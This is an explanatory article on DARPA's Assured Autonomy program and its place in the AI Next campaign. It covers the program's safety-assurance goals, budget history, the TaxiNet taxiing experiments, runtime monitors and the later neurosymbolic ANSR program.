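# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program within the AI Next campaign

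## What Assured Autonomy and AI Next were

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in August 2017 to find ways to produce evidence that a vehicle or other machine is safe when part of its control software comes from machine learning. In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a far larger campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing AI programs. DARPA's stated goal for the campaign was a "third wave" of AI, meaning systems that reason in context and can explain their outputs.

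DARPA works entirely through outside contractors. A program manager, who usually stays three to five years, picks a problem and pays companies and universities to work on it for a fixed term. The agency had about 200 people and more than 200 active programs in 2016, its director, Arati Prabhakar, told a House subcommittee in *Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs* (Prabhakar, 2016). Sandeep Neema managed Assured Autonomy within DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O). The schedule he showed prospective contractors in *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) had three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, running from 2018 to 2022.

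### The safety problem

In the release that launched the program, DARPA (2017) quoted Neema on why existing ways of assuring safety did not carry over to machines that learn. Engineers had traditionally followed a strict standard during development and then tested the finished system to show that it complied. The people who wrote those standards mostly had in mind systems with a human in the loop, and they assumed that systems, "once deployed, do not learn and evolve." A test result is evidence about the system as it was when tested, so if the software keeps changing afterwards, the result no longer describes the system in use.

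DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the program's web page, gives reasons against keeping machine learning out of safety-critical machines. A vehicle with little autonomy ties up human operators, which reduces the benefit of having it. Greater autonomy in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance increasingly depends on machine learning, but DARPA considered the widely used techniques "inherently unpredictable" and without the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness.

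Another approach is statistical. Developers of self-driving cars had taken up the idea of "equivalent levels of safety," which means driving an autonomous vehicle until its accident rate is known and then comparing that rate with the human one. Serious accidents are so rare, though, that observing enough of them takes an enormous amount of driving. Neema's slides, citing a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, give figures of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. (That is 22 million miles a year, about what a hundred cars would cover driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.) Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about unlikely events with grave consequences, which are the events that matter most in a safety argument. One of the example targets Neema gave bidders was a thousandfold cut in physical trials by the last phase, from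 a baseline of between 10,000 and 100,000.

Neema presented those slides on August 15, 2017, at a proposers' day, a meeting for organizations thinking of bidding. One slide compares two car braking systems. In the first, a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses the pedal, a sensor turns the movement into an electronic signal, and a controller applies the brakes. Engineers wrote the rules for every step, so they can predict what the brake will do and test whether it does. The second system brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It has a vision sensor, a trained neural network that interprets the images, and an adaptive controller that learns how the car responds. Neema marked safety assurance as possible for the manual system but not for the automatic one.

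The slide does not explain why, but there seem to be two separate problems. The neural network would be a problem even if it never changed after training, because nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixel values, and without such a definition there is nothing exact to prove. John Launchbury (2017), then the director of I2O, made the same point about face recognition in *Keynote Presentation*, an abstract for a conference on high-confidence software, where he wrote that "it is not clear even how to state a correctness property." The adaptive controller is easier to specify (the car must stop within a certain distance), but its behavior changes as it learns, so earlier test results become less reliable. Neema's remark about systems that learn after deployment fits the controller better than the network.

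DARPA had some reason to be confident in the conventional brake. An earlier program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, used mathematical proof to build control software that would resist attack, and put it on a Little Bird helicopter. Prabhakar told the subcommittee that, in a flight test, a team of hackers could not attack the helicopter's controls even though DARPA had given them the source code. Launchbury found it somewhat ironic that detailed verification of traditional software was becoming feasible just as demand shifted to very different systems.

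### DARPA's terms

A *cyber-physical system* is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Neema drew it as a loop in which sensors measure the thing under control (engineers call it the plant), a controller computes a response, and actuators carry it out. Examples include unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and underwater vehicles.

A *learning-enabled component* is a part of such a system whose behavior depends on "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a learning process, while operating in a dynamic and unstructured environment. A system with even one such component is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. DARPA deliberately kept the definition broad, so it covers classifiers that learn from labeled examples, control policies trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and algorithms that learn how a vehicle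 moves. Both learned parts of the automatic brake are learning-enabled components.

Neema's slides define *assurance* as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence" and an *assurance case* as a "chain of reasoning to establish a claim with given evidence." For the manual brake, the top claim might be that the car stops when the driver presses the pedal. Narrower claims about the sensor, the controller and the actuator would support it, each backed by tests or proofs.

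The program introduced the term *continual assurance*. DARPA defined it as assurance of safety and correct function that engineers give provisionally at design time, and that they or their tools then monitor, update and evaluate during operation, as the system and its environment change. The slides label much of the support for such an assurance case "conditional evidence." For example, if tests of the collision-avoidance network used only daylight images, they support the claim that the brake is safe in daylight. An onboard monitor then has to check that lighting conditions still resemble those in the training data. When they do not, that part of the case no longer holds. DARPA divided the work among design tools, monitoring, assurance cases and test vehicles.

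A provisional declaration that can be revised while the machine is running is weaker than what DARPA described in some of its own material. Neema's slides gave the goal as "to guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments," and the title of the launch release also uses the word "guarantee." A provisional declaration is a guarantee only while its conditions hold and the monitor can detect when they fail.

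### The three waves

The scheme that DARPA later used to present AI Next is best known from Launchbury's talk *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He compared kinds of AI by how well they perceive, learn, abstract and reason. Technica Curiosa published the text under the same title in 2017.

The first wave is handcrafted knowledge. Launchbury's everyday example is the tax program TurboTax. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the software applies them to a person's figures. Systems like this reason well within a narrow domain but do not learn.

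The second wave is statistical learning, in which engineers build a statistical model and train it on data, as they do for face recognition. These systems perceive and learn well but have very little ability to reason. Launchbury called them "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." He showed a picture of a panda that a vision system labeled a gibbon with 99% certainty after an alteration too small for people to notice. Such a mistake is tolerable in a photo album but could be fatal in an automatic braking system.

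The third wave, "contextual adaptation," was mostly still to come. In Launchbury's example of a cat picture, the only justification for a second-wave classifier's answer is that "cat" had the highest probability. He wanted a system that could point to the ears, paws and fur. It would build explanatory models of what it perceives, and might learn from one or two examples where current systems needed 50,000 or more. He spoke of a need to combine handcrafted knowledge with statistical learning, and did not consider the older methods obsolete.

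DARPA had released its video of the talk by February 22, 2017, when the Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reposted the agency's description of it. A week later, Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) called the video a recent release. The three-wave scheme is older than the video. *Three Waves of AI* (2016), a September blog post by a co-founder of the machine-learning company Cogitai, credits a "DARPA synthesis" that the writer had heard from Launchbury at a meeting. A month later, the US government's AI research plan, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, also divided the field's history into three waves. Launchbury was on the task force behind it.

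Prabhakar also has some claim to the idea. Prabhakar's undated slides, *Powerful But Limited*, describe the same three waves in nearly the same words. They mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released and withdrew in March 2016, so they date from that month or later. Their title also echoes remarks from May 2, 2016, when Prabhakar called AI very powerful but "still quite fundamentally limited" (Defense One, *Pentagon research chief*, 2016). The February testimony had described just one new "wave," so the scheme probably took shape at DARPA between the spring and September of 2016. A listener at the time credited Launchbury, though he and Prabhakar may well have worked it out together. By 2020 the scheme was familiar enough that *DARPA's Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (Fouse, Cross and Lapin, 2020) introduced a set of journal articles on "DARPA's Three Waves of AI."

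The definition of the third wave was never quite fixed. The Cogitai co-founder called it "continual learning" and said the name was not settled. In the federal plan, it was "explanatory and general AI technologies," while Launchbury defined it by contextual adaptation. A program about machines that keep learning after deployment fits a wave defined by continual learning much better than one defined by explanation.

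### From Assured Autonomy to AI Next

When DARPA announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, it listed four weaknesses of second-wave systems (DARPA, 2018). They depend on large amounts of good training data, which the campaign's web page, *AI Next Campaign*, calls prohibitively costly to collect, label and vet. They also do not adapt to changing conditions, offer limited performance guarantees, and cannot explain their results to users.

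The complaint about guarantees is almost the same as the one behind Assured Autonomy. The complaint about adaptation fits the program less well. AI Next treated adaptation as an ability machines lacked and should have, while Neema was concerned that a machine that adapts after deployment is no longer covered by the evidence for its safety. The two positions are compatible, since an agency that wants adaptive machines in the field has good reason to fund ways of assuring them. But a program can serve that purpose without making any machine more adaptive.

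Assured Autonomy began about a year before AI Next. DARPA (2017) gave notice of the proposers' day on July 17, 2017, held it on August 15, and publicly announced the program the next day. I2O issued its formal call for proposals on August 18, with a deadline in October, according to HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a record in a commercial database of government contracts. In May 2018 the Department of Defense announced a contract of just under $10 million for HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, to work on tools for generating evidence that learning-enabled systems are safe and correct. HigherGov lists the contract under the Assured Autonomy solicitation. When DARPA launched AI Next four months later as a campaign of "new and existing programs," Assured Autonomy was one of the existing ones, with its goals set and researchers under contract.

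## How Assured Autonomy was classified and funded

### What the $2 billion covered

DARPA called the $2 billion for AI Next a "multi-year investment"; it was not a new appropriation. Congress funds the agency one year at a time, and a program that was running before September 2018 could count toward the total by continuing. DARPA did not give the number of years, and it did not divide the money by program in the announcement or on its two web pages about the campaign.

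In slides dated October 3, 2018, Peter Highnam (2018), DARPA's deputy director, put the president's fiscal 2019 request for the agency at $3.4 billion. If the campaign ran for five years, it would have averaged $400 million a year, or about 12% of that request. Five years is a guess, but the average is close to the $412 million DARPA later requested for AI in fiscal 2023, as part of a $4.1 billion total request, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022).

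DARPA divided the campaign into five areas. New Capabilities covered uses of AI, including in slow office work such as accrediting software for military use. Robust AI was research into how AI systems fail, which DARPA considered poorly understood. Adversarial AI dealt with deliberate attacks, such as altered inputs that fool a model, corrupted training data, and hacking of the software itself. High Performance AI covered faster chips that use less power, and ways to train models with far fewer labeled examples. Next Generation AI was for new algorithms, especially ones that can explain their actions or reason with common sense.

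Assured Autonomy fits Robust AI best, though this is an inference because DARPA did not list the programs in each area. DARPA justified that area by saying that the military needs reliable performance before it can deploy AI, particularly with units in the field. It promised research "both analytic and empirical," which matches Assured Autonomy's combination of proofs and tests. The accreditation work under New Capabilities sounds similar, but its purpose was to use AI to speed up the approval of software in general.

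Highnam's slides group the work under three headings instead: theoretical foundations of machine learning, application of AI to complex defense problems, and common-sense reasoning. The first includes "performance and robustness characteristics," so Assured Autonomy would belong there.

Another part of the campaign, AI Exploration, paid for small, fast projects. DARPA had announced it in July 2018, two months before AI Next. Researchers had 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible, and DARPA aimed to start each project within three months of announcing a topic. In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins (2022), told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had made 244 awards of up to $1 million each, on more than 37 topics. The results had led to at least two larger research investments. Those awards totaled at most $244 million, about an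 eighth of the campaign's $2 billion. Assured Autonomy, by contrast, had a four-year schedule and a single contract worth almost $10 million.

### Which programs belonged to the campaign

DARPA's counts of its AI programs leave the campaign's boundary unclear. When it announced AI Next, DARPA had more than 20 programs trying to advance AI and more than 60 others applying it in some way. Those 80-plus programs were perhaps two-fifths of the agency's total, if that was still near the 2016 figure of 200. In April 2022, Tompkins counted more than 39 programs advancing AI and more than 60 applying it. Yet DARPA's undated web page *AI Next* describes the whole campaign as "some 50 new and existing programs."

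Fifty is more than the number of programs advancing AI in 2018 but less than the total number of AI programs. It could be the number that tried to advance AI at any time during the campaign, since the number of programs advancing AI had almost doubled by 2022 and some of the early ones had presumably ended. The funding makes this reading more plausible. The programs applying AI included the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a microelectronics effort listed at $1.5 billion in Highnam's slides. DARPA can hardly have included the full cost of all those programs in a figure near $2 billion.

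DARPA still included programs that applied AI in its descriptions of AI Next, listing them under New Capabilities on the campaign's main page. Tompkins gave the Senate SIGMA+ as a "representative example" of the campaign. SIGMA+ is a network of sensors meant to detect chemical, biological, nuclear and other attacks on cities. In a trial with the Indianapolis police, researchers used AI-supported algorithms to distinguish simulated chemical threats from the normal background. By that standard, a program needed only to use AI somewhere to count as part of AI Next. Assured Autonomy easily met that standard, so its membership alone is weak evidence of how important it was to the campaign.

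### The "AI investment strategy" slide

One of Highnam's slides, titled "AI investment strategy," is the best evidence that DARPA's leaders included Assured Autonomy in their plans for AI. It dates from less than four weeks after the launch of AI Next and includes both "Assured Autonomy" and "Assurance for machine learning-enabled systems."

The words "Assured Autonomy" on the slide may refer to a field of research rather than the program. The slide also has the labels "Cyber Security," "AI Hardware" and "Machine Learning," which are all fields. In a later call for proposals, DARPA listed "assured autonomy" in lower case as one of I2O's topics, after network security and human-system interaction.

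"Assurance for machine learning-enabled systems" looks more like a description of one program. Other labels on the slide match programs that DARPA was funding at the time, such as Explainable AI and "Cyber hunting at scale," and this one closely matches the purpose of Neema's program. The program is very probably on the slide, under one label or the other. AI Next is not named on the slide, though Highnam listed the campaign among DARPA's recent accomplishments earlier in the presentation.

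### The program's place in the budget

Each year DARPA sends Congress a justification book that explains its budget request program by program. The March 2019 book, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), lists Assured Autonomy under applied research, in the Information and Communications Technology budget line, as part of project IT-04, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis.

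DARPA budgeted Assured Autonomy with AI, but could have put it in the cyber security project under the same budget line. That project had funded High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, the program behind the hack-resistant helicopter, and both programs relied on mathematical proof.

| Fiscal year | Assured Autonomy | All of IT-04 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $15.700 million | $69.197 million | 23% |
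| 2019 | $17.520 million | $96.864 million | 18% |
| 2020 (request) | $25.550 million | $161.168 million | 16% |

Assured Autonomy's share of the project fell in 2019 only because Congress added $25 million for other AI research. Without that money, its share would have been 24%, slightly higher than the year before. The share fell again in 2020 because DARPA requested 46% more for the program but a much larger percentage increase for the rest of the project.

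The three years add up to $58.77 million, about 3% of $2 billion. This percentage is only a rough guide to scale. Fiscal 2018 ended on September 30, 2018, about three weeks after DARPA announced AI Next, so nearly all of that year's money predates the campaign. Without it, the total is $43.07 million, or about 2%. Both totals leave out 2021 and 2022, when the program was due to continue.

DARPA's figures for IT-04 from 2019 to 2024, most of them forecasts, total $966 million, less than half of the $2 billion AI Next budget. The agency also funded AI research outside IT-04. For example, through a computer-hardware project it funded work on radio systems that use machine learning, and one of the IT-04 programs had a companion effort in basic research.

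### Where the first money came from

Assured Autonomy was part of project IT-04 before AI Next existed. It has an entry in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), which dates from February of that year, seven months before AI Next was announced. IT-04 was then called Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation, and more than half of its planned 2018 money was for programs that translated or interpreted text, speech and other media.

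The project had its new name by March 2019. AI Next may have prompted the change, but DARPA also renamed the neighboring project, from Information Assurance and Survivability to Cyber Security, so both new names could have been part of a wider revision of project names. Either way, Assured Autonomy stayed in the same project when the name changed, and DARPA did not move it into an AI project because of the campaign.

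In the February 2018 budget book, DARPA called the program "an outgrowth" of Explainable AI, which funded machine-learning systems that can give reasons for their conclusions. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), from May 2017, three months before Assured Autonomy launched, has no entry for the new program. But its 2018 plans for Explainable AI included combining AI with robust control (engineering methods that keep a machine stable when conditions are uncertain) "to ensure predictable and trustable autonomous operations." By February 2018, this task had disappeared from the Explainable AI plans, and Assured Autonomy had its own entry. DARPA seems to have built the new program around a part of Explainable AI that had little to do with explanation.

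The money came from existing work as well. In both books, the planned 2018 total for the project was $82.108 million. In the second, that total had to cover $14.7 million for Assured Autonomy. DARPA made room by cutting its 2018 plans for three other programs:

- Explainable AI, by $5.394 million
- Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text, a program for extracting information from documents, by $6.394 million
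- LORELEI, a program for translating languages with few available linguists, by $2.912 million

Those cuts add up to exactly $14.7 million. So well before there was a campaign to fund the program, DARPA planned to pay for its first year with money it had intended for other AI and language research.

### The 2020 increase

The 2020 budget request is the first place to look for any extra money that AI Next brought Assured Autonomy, because it was the first that DARPA sent to Congress after announcing the campaign. In February 2018, DARPA had forecast $90.842 million in 2020 for all of IT-04, the project that included Assured Autonomy. In March 2019, it requested $161.168 million, 77% more, and attributed the increase to new AI programs.

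Three programs that started in 2020 made up $63.7 million of the request. One of them, Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, is clearly connected to the campaign. Its applications were assessing people's trustworthiness, accrediting military software, and restoring movement and sensation to patients with central nervous system damage. Highnam had presented researchers with nearly the same challenges in his slides five months earlier: a security clearance in a week, software accreditation in a day, and bridging a break in the spinal cord.

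DARPA attributed the $8.03 million increase for Assured Autonomy to accelerating development and to tests of the technology on several autonomous platforms. In February 2018, it had given almost the same reasons for a smaller increase planned for 2019.

Some of that repetition probably reflects a delay. In February 2018, DARPA planned to produce "assurance challenge problems," test cases for different kinds of autonomous systems, during fiscal 2018, and to apply the program's tools to platforms in 2019. A year later, it planned the same tasks for 2019 and 2020. The contract with HRL Laboratories dates from May 2018, more than halfway through the fiscal year, so a late start would explain the change. With that start, the 18-month first phase would have ended near the beginning of fiscal 2020. The program might well have needed more money for its second phase even without the campaign.

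DARPA planned to spend part of the 2020 money on making two methods work for larger systems. These were formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has certain safety properties, and algorithms that re-evaluate an assurance case as conditions change. Researchers would also build monitors to detect when a machine's incoming data no longer resemble its training data. They would then check how much their results depended on modeling assumptions and try the tools on several platforms that interested the military.

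DARPA asked for 46% more for Assured Autonomy in 2020, 38% more for Explainable AI, and 41% more for AIDA, a program for comparing conflicting interpretations of events. These similar increases are some evidence of a general decision to spend more on AI, and AI Next would be the obvious source of such a decision. But DARPA did not mention the campaign in its budget entry for Assured Autonomy, and it gave a separate reason for each program's increase.

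### After 2020

It is unclear how much DARPA spent on the program. Even the 2020 amount is uncertain, because Congress does not have to grant a request in full. HigherGov's database record for the parent budget line, *Information & Communications Technology*, shows $416.9 million in actual 2020 funding, compared with the $442.6 million DARPA requested. If Assured Autonomy had stayed at its requested 2020 level through 2022, it would have cost a total of about $110 million. That estimate is probably high, since programs often shrink as they finish, as LORELEI did. The Pentagon's test office still featured Assured Autonomy on its website in May 2022, with DARPA as the sponsor.

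DARPA now marks AI Next as complete on both of its web pages about the campaign, but gives neither an end date nor a final total. The old budget line had $364.8 million in fiscal 2025, and DARPA requested nothing for it in 2026. HigherGov's summary indicates that many of its research efforts moved to new lines, so the lack of a request does not mean that DARPA stopped funding AI. DARPA was also rearranging other parts of its budget at the time. According to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), an analysis of the 2026 request, the new projects include work that DARPA had previously funded as Network-Centric Warfare Technology.

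Research on Assured Autonomy's subject continued after the program's planned end in 2022. HigherGov's list of more recent work in IT-04 includes research on "trustworthy autonomy" that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and on transferring autonomy reliably from simulation to real vehicles.

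## Whether Assured Autonomy was third-wave AI

Assured Autonomy mostly did not use third-wave methods, but its aims were closer to those of the third wave. Its researchers built tools around ordinary neural networks to find failures before a machine ran, detect problems while it ran, and keep the argument for its safety up to date. An experimental aircraft that steered itself along a runway is the clearest example of the difference between the program's methods and aims, because researchers published measurements of its performance.

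### Looking for failures in advance

Boeing built the taxiing system, called TaxiNet, for the program. A camera on the right wing filmed the runway. From each image, a neural network estimated how far the plane was from the centerline and how far its nose pointed away from the runway's direction. A conventional, handwritten controller then steered the plane, so the network was the only part of the system that used machine learning.

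The first part of the program's method was assurance at design time, through proofs and simulations that engineers complete before a machine goes into use. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches simulations for failures. Boeing wanted the plane to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Many simulated runs started as much as 8 meters off it, so for those the researchers required only that the plane come within 1.5 meters in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They wrote this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times, so the software could score how close each run came to breaking it.

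They then described the conditions the plane might meet, including the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, and ran more than 4,000 random combinations in a flight simulator. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and the plane left the runway in 9.1%.

The reasons for the failures are more useful to a safety argument than the percentages. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and about 1,450 meters down the runway, where a second runway crossed it and interrupted its markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the picture was bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow moved across the image after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures with the plane's true position in place of the network's estimates. The plane met the requirement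 every time, which showed that the failures came from the network and not the controller.

New training images, drawn from the full range of conditions, raised the success rate to 82%. A network whose training images covered those conditions more evenly scored 83% and left the runway in 0.6% of runs. Another, with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway, scored 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs. Fremont and colleagues still called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system," but noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

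This evidence is conditional in DARPA's sense because it applies only to daylight, one runway and whatever the simulator models correctly. It is also weaker than proof, since a search that finds no failure may have missed one. In slides for ARLIS's January 2021 panel *Should You Rely on That AI?*, Neema listed the lack of a specification among the obstacles to assuring learned components ("Data is the specification!"). He added that "undefined behaviors lurk around regions of well-defined behavior," which fits an aircraft that steers well at noon but loses the centerline at two o'clock.

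### Monitoring and updating the safety argument

While the machine is running, monitors check that the conditions the evidence depends on still hold. DARPA also wanted them to enforce hard safety limits regardless of what the learned component did. For the aircraft, researchers developed an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an abnormal input and selects a safe response.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a live exercise with a small test aircraft at the end of the first phase. When an obstacle appeared, the software detected it and steered the plane around it, and the plane carried on with its task. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, the software determined that stopping was safest and held the plane, suspending its task until it could safely continue.

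The last part of the method was dynamic assurance, which means reassessing the safety argument as conditions change. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, worked out one way to do this for a taxiing system with the same design as TaxiNet. They reduced the claim "the aircraft is tracking the centerline" to the probability that the plane's true distance from the centerline, its cross-track error (CTE), is under two meters, written Pr(|CTE| < 2 m).

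The aircraft cannot observe its true position directly, so the researchers built a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that connects each moment to the one before. It combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates and the likely earlier position. The model divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of them inside the two-meter limit, and adds up the probabilities of those seven to get the probability that the plane is within the limit. It can also forecast the plane's position a few steps ahead. If a detector flags an image as unusual, the model stops treating that image as good evidence of where the plane is.

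With unfamiliar inputs, the model spreads its probability evenly over the nine strips. This accurately represents ignorance, but seven of the strips still add up to 78%. An alarm set to stop the plane when that total fell below 75% would therefore never go off in this case.

Asaadi and colleagues thought it made more sense to revise the assurance case between missions than to have the aircraft rewrite it while moving, because such an argument exists mainly to convince people. Only the number would change during a mission. They also left using that number to update the case to future work, so in mid-2020 this part of the program was less dynamic than its name suggested.

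### Targets and first-phase tests

At the 2017 proposers' day, DARPA had shown bidders how far these methods might advance:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that design tools can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
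| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
| Physical trials | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of baseline | 0.01 of baseline | 0.001 of baseline |

A dimension here is one of the quantities needed to describe a system's state, such as its speed or heading. The overhead is the share of the system's normal computing resources that monitoring uses. Meeting the target in the last row would leave engineers needing only 10 to 100 physical trials. DARPA offered these targets as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own measures. In its 2020 account of the first phase, the agency gave no figures for any of the targets and no success rates.

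That account also covers tests on land and underwater. HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research center on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL's tools searched for situations in which a neural network would be unsafe, and the researchers confirmed in simulation that those situations led to unsafe behavior. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and not-ground so that the vehicle could avoid obstacles. HRL had computer-checked safety proofs for mathematical models of its learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the model. This combination is the most rigorous of the three, because the proof depends on a condition that the monitor can check.

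Teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected seafloor equipment without a map. DARPA reported that the vehicle saved a large amount of time and energy and that one mission could do the work of several. Those are benefits of autonomy and show little about assurance unless the vehicle was also safer. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technologies.

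### The case for and against the label

One argument for calling Assured Autonomy third-wave AI is that it addressed changing conditions, performance guarantees and trust, which were all part of DARPA's case for a new wave.

The program's methods provide a better argument for calling it third-wave. Launchbury had said the third wave would need to combine handcrafted knowledge with statistical learning, and Assured Autonomy had both. Neema's 2021 slides list theorem provers, logic solvers and contingency rules alongside the neural networks. An aircraft that stops because it detects that its camera is no longer reliable is also, in a loose sense, taking account of context.

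But the logic stayed outside the network. The monitor did not change how TaxiNet's network estimated the plane's position, and engineers had provided the monitor's possible responses. DARPA expected bidders to assure neural networks, decision trees, reinforcement learning and other statistical learning techniques, all of them second-wave.

The program also did little about explanation. An assurance case gives people reasons to trust a whole machine, but it does not explain why the network put the centerline in the wrong place on a sunny afternoon. The Berkeley researchers had to form a hypothesis about shadows and run an experiment to explain that error.

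One project, the software company Galois' "Leveraging Symbolic Representations for Safe and Assured Learning," came closer to third-wave AI. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan to turn test results into symbolic descriptions of learned controllers and to train networks to be provably correct. This work would have dealt with the learned component more directly than a monitor does. However, the symbols were meant to help engineers verify the controller, which would not itself have reasoned with them.

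Assured Autonomy fits much better with AI Next's work on making existing AI robust than with its search for a new kind of AI. It was third-wave only if the term covers any research on second-wave weaknesses, and readers learn very little from a label that broad.

### ANSR, the later program

DARPA's later plans support this reading. In June 2022, DARPA (2022) announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), with Neema as program manager. In a speaker biography, DARPA credits him with conceiving both Assured Autonomy and ANSR. ANSR was to put symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and concepts, inside the learning system.

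In its 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with tools that explore a system's behavior, monitors and recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It described two remaining problems. Engineers who found a defect in a network could only retrain it, with no guarantee that this would remove the defect. And a system that kept falling back on its recovery behavior would stay safe but might not complete its mission.

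TaxiNet is an example of both. When the Berkeley researchers gave one retrained network further training on extra pictures of the troublesome intersection, its overall success rate fell from 82% to 73%. The same amount of extra training on general pictures raised it from 82% to 85%. An aircraft that stops whenever its view is unclear will avoid collisions but may not reach the end of the runway.

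DARPA proposed alternating between two kinds of learning. A neural network would first be trained on the data. The system would then look for a combination of known elements, such as equations or small programs, that could reproduce the data, and use what it found to guide the next round of training. In operation, it would work toward an answer consistent with both the network and that combination. For example, a taxiing system built this way might use the position of the sun to work out where the plane's shadow should fall, and ignore the dark shape in the picture. DARPA presented the procedure as a sketch and expected teams to propose others.

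The test was much harder than taxiing. A person would choose an area of a dense city, and an autonomous system would survey it alone, identify friendly, hostile and neutral parties, and stay safe as it moved. DARPA wanted the system to perform ten times better than existing baselines and to lose less than 5% in performance when testers changed the scene. Testing was to begin in gaming environments and end with a live exercise at a military site. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists teams including Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Collins Aerospace, all three of which had worked on Assured Autonomy.

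Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), an analyst's article, accepts the three-wave scheme and describes ANSR as an attempt to combine the first two waves. It says the third has not yet fully arrived. Its budget figures for ANSR total about $46.6 million for fiscal 2023 to 2026, falling from $19 million to $4 million in the last year. The analyst attributes the drop to a budget reorganization and probably to ANSR being nearly finished.

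*Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) makes a case for the general approach. Alvaro Velasquez, who was managing ANSR by September 2023, and Neema co-wrote it with others. The paper describes an off-road driving system that combines neural networks with the physical laws of motion. The system predicted a vehicle's movement as well as the best existing method, with 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. The paper offers this as evidence for neurosymbolic AI in general, not as a result of ANSR. The result is evidence of efficiency and does not guarantee safety.

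Adding reasoning does not necessarily fix bad perception. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) presents a system that helps drones choose landing sites by mapping the scene from camera images and applying explicit safety rules to the map. In 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials with real hardware connected to a simulation, it was more robust than small learning-based systems. Its main limitation was that when the vision network mislabeled something, the system applied its rules to a false description of the scene. Every TaxiNet failure that the Berkeley researchers traced was also a perception failure, so rules would have helped that aircraft only if they could correct the network's output.

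### Contextual reasoning since 2018

When DARPA launched AI Next, it presented reasoning in context as something machines still had to learn. This is now out of date as a general statement about AI. Large language models can reason through problems in mathematics, programming and many other subjects, and can use background information that a person gives them in a few sentences. These abilities came mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power, a trend DARPA was still calling unsustainable in 2022.

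This fits poorly with the wave scheme, which implies that progress would come from bringing handcrafted knowledge back. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued nearly the opposite. His "bitter lesson" is that, over the history of AI, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that depend on human knowledge. Sutton was not writing about DARPA's scheme, but if he is right, the third wave could turn out to be second-wave methods at a larger scale.

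Velasquez and colleagues reply that scaling works but uses too much energy and money, and that symbolic knowledge could give far smaller models similar abilities. They regard the two approaches as complementary. This is a good argument for a military that has to run software on small vehicles with little data. It is a weaker answer to Sutton's historical point, which was about what works best in the long run, not what is cheapest.

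In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus dispute the idea that scaling is enough, pointing to continuing problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models. Their objection concerns reliability more than ability, and TaxiNet shows how much the two can differ. The network with the highest overall success rate was worse than the other retrained networks on most of the runway, because its gains came from the intersection. A model's average score over many tasks is even less useful to an engineer who needs to know what a vehicle will do in a particular kind of light, partly because written tests don't measure steering.

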